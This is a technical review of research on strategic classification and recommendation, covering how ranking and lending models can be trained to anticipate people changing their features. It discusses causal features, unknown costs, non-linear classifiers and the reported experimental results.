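In recommendation, the people who respond are often content creators. In *Performative Recommendation* (2023), Eilat and Rosenfeld study creators who change their items to rank higher. If many creators try to reach the same audience, their items become more alike. The usual remedy is to re-rank the list so that similar items don't appear together, but this doesn't change the items themselves. Eilat and Rosenfeld instead train the ranking model so that creators gain by making their items less alike.

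Their model represents each item $x_j$ and each user $u_i$ as a vector of length 1, and an item scores higher with a user the more closely their directions match. Creators care about their average score among the users who might see their item. If $\tilde v_j$ is the average direction of those users, rescaled to length 1, the creator's best response is to turn the item to the direction of $\tilde v_j + 2\alpha x_j$, where $\alpha$ sets the cost of change. When change is free, the item moves all the way to $\tilde v_j$. When it is expensive, the item stays close to where it was. The system learns the user vectors, so it can influence where each creator goes. It chooses them to maximise

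$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{NDCG}(y_i, r_i) + \lambda\, \text{div}(X_i^f, r_i^f)$$

NDCG is a standard measure of ranking quality, which equals 1 when the most relevant items come first. The second term is the diversity of the top items after creators have responded, so it penalises sameness that the model would cause. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much diversity counts.

The system's influence over items depends on which users see them. Eilat and Rosenfeld prove that if two items have exactly the same audience and changing them carries no penalty, they end up identical whatever the system does. But if the items share at least two users and each also has one user the other lacks, the system can drive them to opposite extremes by giving the shared users vectors that cancel out and the other two users opposite vectors. These vectors need not resemble the users' real tastes, so in practice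 the need for accurate rankings limits how far apart the system can push the items.

Eilat and Rosenfeld tested the method on Yelp data with 236 users and 1,520 restaurants, over ten rounds of retraining and simulated changes by restaurants. When changes were fairly easy to make, training for ranking quality alone cut diversity by about 40%, and re-ranking helped only a little. With $\lambda$ set to keep ranking quality at about 0.9, the new method quickly doubled diversity and kept it there. A version that rewarded the diversity of current items, without anticipating changes, kept only about 80% of the original diversity at the same ranking quality. When they switched the diversity term off after five rounds, the gains disappeared immediately.

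The method can also fail when the system's estimate of how hard features are to change is wrong. It worked well with moderate errors, but diversity fell sharply when change was much easier than estimated. The simulation also overstates what restaurants can do, because it lets them adjust dozens of features gradually and with equal ease, including their noise level and whether they serve seafood.

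### When changes are real

When a restaurant adds seafood to its menu, the change is real, and some users will like the restaurant more for it. Eilat and Rosenfeld include this effect in their simulation, but their training objective measures ranking quality only on current items, because predicting the relevance of items after they change is a hard causal problem. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) addresses that problem for yes-or-no decisions.

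They divide features into causal ones, which affect the true outcome, and correlative ones, which only help to predict it. In an example from Góis and colleagues, income affects whether a borrower repays, while education may predict repayment only because it reflects the borrower's background. Background is then an unobserved cause $u$. If $x_c$ stands for the causal features and $h^*$ for the true rule that produces outcomes, the aim is to minimise

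$$\Pr\big[f(x^f) \neq h^*(x_c^f, u)\big]$$

where the superscript $f$ marks features after people respond. In the usual problem, a person's label stays the same when they move. Here it can change.

The two kinds of feature lead to different distribution shifts. Suppose a bank looks only at education, and applicants respond by taking a quick course. They now look like people who always had the qualification, but they are no more likely to repay. This changes both the mix of features among applicants and the relationship between a given feature and repayment. It is ordinary strategic classification, and the original data are enough to find the best classifier.

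Now suppose the bank looks only at income, and income is unrelated to the unobserved causes. Someone who raises their income to a certain level then repays as often as people who already earned that much. The mix of incomes changes while the repayment rate at each income stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. This is easier to handle in principle, but people may move to income levels where the system has seen few examples. A bank that ignores education also loses the information it gives about background.

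Horowitz and Rosenfeld's algorithm uses both kinds of feature. After starting with data on people who haven't yet responded, it repeats four steps for ten rounds:

1. Fit an estimated labelling function $h$, which predicts outcomes from causal and correlative features. The correlative features stand in for the unobserved causes.
2. Train the classifier with the strategic hinge. For anyone who would move, replace the recorded label with the prediction of $h$ for their new causal features and their old correlative ones.
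3. Deploy the classifier and record the features and outcomes of a new group of people.
4. Estimate what the new group's correlative features were before they responded, and add the result to the data for $h$.

The fourth step is necessary because a person who games a correlative feature destroys the information it carried about the unobserved causes. Each person who moved went in a straight line to the boundary, so their possible starting points form a short line segment. The algorithm averages over that segment, giving more weight to points where the original data was denser.

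An optional exploration term rewards classifiers that lead people into regions with little data, so that $h$ can learn what happens there. In one artificial test the algorithm made no progress without this term and reached 100% accuracy with it. The people who move bear the burden of these experiments.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested the algorithm on credit-card fraud and on the review-spam data that Hardt and colleagues used. In the table, welfare is the average value of the prediction to users minus what they spent on changes.

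| Method | Card fraud accuracy | Card fraud welfare | Spam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy-blind training | 66.7% | 0.25 | 75.4% |
| Strategy-blind, retrained each round | 75.8% | −0.06 | 77.2% |
| SERM | 78.4% | −0.16 | 84.0% |
| Causal method | 86.6% | −0.48 | 92.4% |
| Causal method with exploration | 87.8% | −0.65 | 92.7% |

The causal method gained accuracy on card fraud by getting people to make changes that turned their true label positive. This happened for 11.8% of people, or 13.8% with exploration, compared with 1.6% under SERM. Despite these real improvements, users were worse off on average, because many more of them had the burden of changing their features.

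On the spam data, changing one causal feature helped up to a point and did harm beyond it. The gain came from not encouraging people to go past that point. SERM did encourage them to, which turned 7.2% of them from positive to negative. Under its own assumptions, SERM's accuracy was 91.2%, about 7 points higher than its actual accuracy.

Both tests depend heavily on what the researchers built into them. They simulated both the responses and the outcomes, since no dataset records what would have happened to someone with different features. The fraud data contain only 492 real frauds, so the researchers generated more. Most of the features are anonymous mathematical combinations of the original ones, and the researchers simply designated six as causal. They also added the trap to the spam data themselves. The results show that the algorithm can exploit causal structure where it exists, but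 they are little evidence of how often it exists in real data.

The algorithm also needs to know which features are causal. Accuracy fell slowly as Horowitz and Rosenfeld deliberately mislabelled more of them. With every feature mislabelled, the algorithm was about as accurate as SERM on card fraud and still more accurate on spam. Leaving out the doubtful features reduced accuracy much more than mislabelling them.

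### Whether causal features are enough

Góis and colleagues ask when a system can do without correlative features. They prove that a classifier using only causal features can classify people without error if unobserved causes matter only within a limited range and people are able to move out of that range.

In their worked example, a person has one causal feature between −1 and 1, and an unobserved cause that is present half the time. The true outcome is positive when the feature is above 0, or above −0.5 if the unobserved cause is present, so the feature alone doesn't determine the outcome between −0.5 and 0. If nobody moves, a classifier with its cut-off at 0 rejects some people whose true outcome is positive. If people can move by at least 0.5, everyone in the uncertain range moves up to 0, as does anyone lower who can reach it, and their outcome is then positive with or without the unobserved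 cause. The classifier then makes no errors, even if people later become willing to move further. It is the best linear classifier once people can move by a third, although it still makes some errors until they can move by 0.5. If they can move only somewhat less than a third, using the correlative feature as well improves accuracy.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld found that retraining on causal features alone did much worse than their full method. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the outcome has no random element and that pushing a causal feature in the right direction never makes the outcome worse. The card-fraud test breaks the first assumption, and the trap in the spam test breaks the second.

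Góis and colleagues also consider random outcomes, for a system that trains only on data from before people respond. They measure cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes without limit. The loss after people respond has an upper bound if the system uses only causal features, but not if it uses all features, because people can make the correlative ones arbitrarily misleading. This guarantee concerns the worst case. In simulations, the causal classifier did much better when correlative features were easy to change, and slightly worse when causal features were.

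Góis and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, users lose on average when a system starts to anticipate their responses, if they care only about being approved and what they have to do for it. But undeserved approval can harm them later, as when someone gets a mortgage and then loses the home. When welfare includes that harm, users can gain from a stricter system.

Suppose a yes is worth 1 to a user, and the stricter system raises the average cost of users' changes by 0.05. It also gives a correct no to 10% of users who would have had an undeserved yes, and leads another 10% to make real improvements and deserve the yes they get. Nobody loses a deserved yes. Users lose 0.15 on average, but 20% of them avoid the later harm of an undeserved yes, so users gain overall if that harm is greater than 0.75.

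The card-fraud figures don't count any later harm, so this result doesn't overturn them. Whether users gain depends on how much an undeserved approval harms them, and Góis and colleagues vary that harm in simulations but don't estimate it for any real decision. Their most realistic test takes income and age from a credit dataset and simulates everything else, including applicants who incur a penalty for changing their age. They find the best classifiers by searching a grid of possible weights, which is feasible with two features but not with many, and leave practical training methods to future work.

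## How the methods were corrected, extended and used

The response layer and the strategic hinge both need a formula for what it costs people to change their features, and real systems seldom have one. Most research on unknown costs assumes the system can deploy a classifier, observe how people respond, and adjust. But a financial regulator may get only one attempt, and in some fields a single bad round does lasting harm. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Elan Rosenfeld and Nir Rosenfeld ask what a system can guarantee if it must commit to one classifier without knowing the cost. They also note that the group's 2021 training method has no guarantees, repair one of the group's 2022 proofs, and extend the strategic hinge to many more costs.

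### The repaired proof and a more general hinge

The 2022 proof bounded the expected error on new data by the training loss plus an allowance for how flexible the classifiers are. A standard measure of flexibility is how well the classifiers can fit labels chosen by coin flips. The score in the strategic hinge is the ordinary score $w^\top x$ plus $2\|w\|$ for movement. The proof dropped the second term. Although this term is the same for everyone, it can still improve the fit to the coin flips slightly, because $w$ can be made longer or shorter depending on whether heads outnumber tails.

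With the missing part restored, the error rate after people respond is at most the strategic hinge loss on the training data plus

$$\frac{B(4X+u_*) + 3\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of examples, $B$ and $X$ limit the size of the classifier and of the features, and $u_*$ is the furthest anyone will move. The restored part contributes $u_*B/\sqrt{n}$. If $u_*=2$, $B=1$ and there are 10,000 examples, it adds 0.02. It shrinks with more data as fast as the rest of the bound does, so the correction weakens the guarantee without overturning it.

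The 2022 formula for the hinge also assumed that cost is straight-line distance. What matters in general is how much score a person can gain for the most they are willing to spend. Suppose a classifier gives two features weights of 3 and 4, and people will spend up to 2. If cost is straight-line distance, the best move raises the score by 5 per unit, or 10 in total. If cost is the sum of the changes to each feature, the person does best to put everything into the second feature, and gains 8. If the second feature is also four times as expensive to change as the first, the first becomes the better choice and the gain is 6. Mathematicians call the gain per unit of cost the dual norm, $\|w\|_*$, and the general hinge is

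$$\max\{0,\; 1 - y\,(w^\top x + u_*\|w\|_*)\}$$

### Why a slightly wrong cost can ruin accuracy

This formula still requires the right cost function. Suppose every qualified person has a feature value of 0.01, every unqualified person has −0.01, and people will move up to 2 units. A cut-off at 2 makes no mistakes. But if people will move up to 2.05 units, the same cut-off accepts everyone, and if they will move only up to 1.95, it accepts nobody. Elan and Nir Rosenfeld prove that data like this exist for any two cost functions that weight the features differently. Each cost function has a perfect classifier, but if half the population is qualified, any classifier that is perfect under one is wrong about half the people under the other.

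Those data are contrived, so the paper also considers two bell-shaped groups of equal size. Training with the wrong cost then raises the error rate by

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) - \frac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-\epsilon}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{m+\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where $m$ is the distance from each group's centre to the midpoint between them, $\sigma$ is the spread of each group, and $\epsilon$ is the error in how far the system expects people to move. $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

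Suppose people are classified on one feature, with the unqualified group centred at −2, the qualified group at 2, and a spread of 1. If nobody moved, a cut-off at 0 would be right about 97.7% of people. If a positive decision is worth 2 and each unit of movement costs 0.2, people will move up to 10 units. A system designed for that cost publishes a cut-off of 10 and is still right about 97.7% of people. A system designed for a cost of 0.25 allows for moves of only 8 units, so it publishes a cut-off of 8. Everyone who started above −2 can reach that cut-off, including half of the unqualified group, and accuracy falls to 75%.

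An error of 0.05 in the cost was this harmful because the true cost of movement was low. If the true cost were 1 and the estimate 1.05, the system's estimate of the distance would be off by only about 0.1, and its accuracy would hardly change. Cost estimates therefore need to be most precise for the features that are easiest to change.

Deliberately overestimating how far people will move doesn't solve the problem. If the designer assumed moves of up to 12, the published cut-off would be 12. Half of the qualified group could not reach it, and accuracy would again be 75%.

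### Training for the worst plausible cost

In a 2024 paper, Elan and Nir Rosenfeld propose specifying a set of plausible costs and training for whichever is worst. Levanon and Nir Rosenfeld had tried this on artificial data in 2021. The 2024 paper adds algorithms that provably approach the best possible result.

One task is to find the cost that maximizes a given classifier's loss. The cost affects the loss only through one number, the dual norm. As the dual norm rises, the loss rises for unqualified people and falls for qualified ones, in each case along a line with at most one bend. The total loss can therefore peak only at a bend or at an end of the plausible range, so an algorithm can sort the bends and check them in order.

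The strategic hinge also isn't convex, so gradient training can get stuck. This happens because the movement term lowers the loss of qualified people. Adding a penalty of $\lambda u_*\|w\|_*$ cancels this effect once $\lambda$ is at least the share of qualified people in the population. An ordinary penalty on the length of $w$ would have to be far larger when some features are easy to change.

Training then alternates between finding the worst cost and taking a gradient step to reduce the loss under that cost. After $T$ steps, the gap between the model's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable one is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. A second algorithm, for data that arrive in small batches, is almost as fast. It keeps a list of possible costs and gives more weight to those that currently produce the highest loss.

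The guarantee holds only if the true cost is in the set. It also applies to the hinge loss with its penalty, which can be well above the actual error rate. The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show how much accuracy a system would give up in ordinary conditions to get this protection.

### What flexible models lose

With a linear classifier and a known cost of this kind, users' responses need not reduce the best achievable accuracy. Everyone who moves does so in the same direction and can raise their score by the same amount, so a higher cut-off cancels the effect. Trachtenberg and Nir Rosenfeld show in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* that this does not hold in general for non-linear classifiers.

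The people who end up with a yes are those the classifier accepts as they are, plus everyone close enough to move into the accepted region. If people will move up to a distance $r$, one can draw the resulting region by placing a disc of radius $r$ around every accepted point. That region can't contain an isolated patch smaller than the disc, a strip narrower than it, or a sharp outward corner. Where the classifier's boundary has curvature $\kappa$, the boundary of the resulting region typically has curvature

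$$\kappa_\Delta = \frac{\kappa}{1 + r\kappa}$$

For example, if people will move up to 2 units to be accepted, an accepted disc of radius 1 becomes one of radius 3, and its curvature falls from 1 to 1/3. If people will move up to $r$ units, the new boundary's outward curvature can't exceed $1/r$, however sharply the original boundary bends outward. Small rejected regions inside an accepted region disappear.

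Neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough one can fit practically any pattern. When people change their features in response to the classifier, the network can still draw any boundary, but it can't produce every pattern of final decisions. Suppose a qualified person is at 0, two unqualified people are at −0.5 and 0.5, and each will move up to 2 units to be accepted. To accept the qualified person, a classifier must accept some point between −2 and 2, which at least one of the others can also reach. Any classifier therefore gets at least one of the three wrong, although a flexible one would make no mistakes if nobody moved. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that, for any number of features, there are data on which no classifier beats giving everyone the more common label.

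They also simulated overlapping groups and calculated an upper limit on any classifier's accuracy on the sample after people respond. The limit fell as the groups overlapped more and people moved further. When the overlap was large, it stayed well above the best linear classifier's accuracy, so flexible models remain worth using. Part of the drop may not matter in practice. Without responses the limit is always 100%, because a flexible enough model can memorise the sample, and memorising noise doesn't help with new people.

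Users' responses can also change whether a class of classifiers is learnable from examples. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld showed that they can make an unlearnable class learnable, and conjectured that they never make a learnable class unlearnable when cost is a measure of distance. Filmus, Moran and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a one-feature example.

### Training neural networks

Training a neural network to account for people's responses requires working out what those responses would be. A common shortcut replaces the yes-or-no decision with the classifier's score and assumes that people maximise score minus cost. With a linear classifier and a squared-distance cost, this moves everyone by the same amount wherever they start, so some people go further than they need to and others stop short of the boundary even though reaching it would have been worth the cost.

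Jack Geary and Henry Gouk at the University of Edinburgh and Boyan Gao at Oxford proposed a better approximation. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, look for the cheapest change that gets a yes and is worth making:

$$\min_{z}\; c(x,z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \ge \epsilon,\;\; c(x,z) < 2$$

Here $h$ is the network's score and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The solver turns both conditions into penalties. It adjusts $z$ to reduce the cost plus the penalties, while increasing the penalty for any condition that $z$ violates. If the final $z$ isn't classified as positive, or its cost is too high, the solver leaves the simulated person unchanged. The solver can miss a worthwhile change, so it may undercount the people who would game the classifier. It can't overcount them, because the final check prevents it from moving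 anyone who would do better to stay.

Better responses alone did little to improve training. On a public credit dataset, a network trained with them was 54.3% accurate when simulated people responded, compared with 50.0% for a network trained without them. When nobody responded, the first network was 62.5% accurate and the second was 73.6% accurate.

In their 2026 paper, Geary and colleagues add a second term to the gradient:

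$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta}\,\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}$$

The first term measures how the loss changes with the network's parameters $\theta$ if people stay where they have moved. The second accounts for people moving somewhere else when the network changes, and computing it relies on the same principle as Levanon's response layer.

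In theory, the loss is flat for everyone who moves, the same problem that led Levanon and Rosenfeld to the strategic hinge. If the solver were exact, the two terms of this total gradient would cancel for those people, and they would contribute nothing to training. Geary and colleagues limit the solver's steps and approximate the second term, so the cancellation may be incomplete in practice. The case for the method therefore depends on its results.

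The table gives strategic accuracy for a small neural network on nine datasets. The two alternating methods switch between computing responses and updating the network using only the first term. One uses the older score-based responses, and the other uses the constrained responses described above.

| Dataset | Strategy-blind | Alternating, score-based | Alternating, constrained | Total gradient |
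|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Customer Churn | 80.8% | 67.6% | 81.3% | 85.5% |
| Credit card default | 81.6% | 81.3% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Employee | 74.9% | 76.6% | 76.8% | 76.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 64.2% |
| Houses | 93.3% | 93.2% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| HR Analytics | 78.8% | 80.3% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| mobile c36 | 62.2% | 63.6% | 86.0% | 64.5% |
| Statlog | 71.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 71.0% |
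| Water Quality | 60.1% | 57.6% | 58.3% | 62.3% |

The total gradient is best on six datasets and ties with strategy-blind training on Statlog. Several of its leads are small, and those on the Employee and credit card data, at 0.3 points or less, are within the margin of error. The gains on Bank Customer Churn and Give Me Some Credit, of about 4 and 3 points, are more convincing. But on mobile c36 it scores more than 21 points below the simpler method that leaves out the second term, a gap about twice the sum of its six leads.

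Levanon's methods are not among the baselines, so the table doesn't show whether a neural network trained this way beats a linear model trained with the strategic hinge. The simulation also favors people who game the system. Every feature is equally easy to change, and Geary and colleagues set the cost of changes so that about half of the people could game an ordinary linear classifier.

### Use by other researchers

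Geary and colleagues treat the group's work mainly as a starting point to improve on. They cite the response layer, the strategic hinge and Eilat's graph paper as examples of a field confined to linear models, and they credit SERM to Sundaram and colleagues. They directly reuse only a two-group artificial dataset from Levanon's 2022 paper, which they use to check their simulated responses by eye.

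*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) builds on the group's methods much more directly. It extends the strategic hinge to changes that can make people truly more qualified, and uses the earlier version as a baseline. The researchers work at two institutes in Hyderabad. They may not be entirely independent of the group, since one of them, Ganesh Ghalme, shares a name with the first author listed on *Strategic Classification in the Dark*.

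Their algorithm estimates the chance that a move turns an unqualified person into a qualified one. Suppose the repayment rate is 40% among people with an applicant's current features and 70% among people with the features the applicant would move to. For someone who would otherwise default, the chance of becoming a repayer is $(0.7-0.4)/(1-0.4)$, or 50%. The loss then counts that person as half qualified and half unqualified. The estimate assumes that people who move to new features repay as often as people who already had them. This assumption fails for features that only correlate with repayment, like education in the example from Góis and colleagues.

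The extended method had the lowest error on four of five datasets. On income data from the US census, its error was 6.4%, compared with 19.5% for the original strategic hinge. The test setup favoured the extended method, because Shrivastava and colleagues simulated outcomes that change when people change their features, while the original hinge assumes that outcomes stay fixed.

They also prove that, under their assumptions, the best classifier for ordinary strategic classification makes no more errors than the best strategy-blind one, even when some improvements are real. A system that can't estimate how changes affect outcomes would then do at least as well by preparing for gaming as by ignoring it. But the theorem is about the best possible classifiers, and trained ones can do much worse. On law-school data, the classifier trained with the original hinge had an error of 30.1%, compared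 with 5.3% for a strategy-blind one.

In 2022, Levanon and Rosenfeld gave a general form of the strategic hinge, meant to cover many kinds of response. When Hikri and Rosenfeld tried to apply it to a system that announces a set of possible classifiers, they found it intractable, because it required solving one optimisation problem inside another, with conditions that change abruptly. They returned to the simple linear version and replaced its fixed $2\|w\|$ with an amount that depends on how far each person is from satisfying every announced classifier. On artificial data, strategy-blind training reached 62.9% and the ordinary strategic hinge 88.4%. The new loss reached 94.5% with two announced classifiers and 99.2% with three.

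Some other research on strategic behaviour shares the group's problem but has little use for its training methods. In work by Cohen and colleagues on Bayesian strategic classification, which Hikri and Rosenfeld compare with their own, the classifier is fixed and the system chooses only what to reveal about it. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies a question closer to performative prediction. Its system uses ordinary training and repeatedly retrains on past applicants, whom it has labelled with its own predictions. Xie and Zhang prove that the system accepts a larger share of applicants every round, even though the share who are qualified can fall.

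Industry has shown some interest. NatWest Group, a British bank, funded the 2025 paper by Geary, Gao and Gouk. But they tested their method on a public dataset with simulated applicants, so the funding is not evidence that the bank uses the method to make lending decisions.
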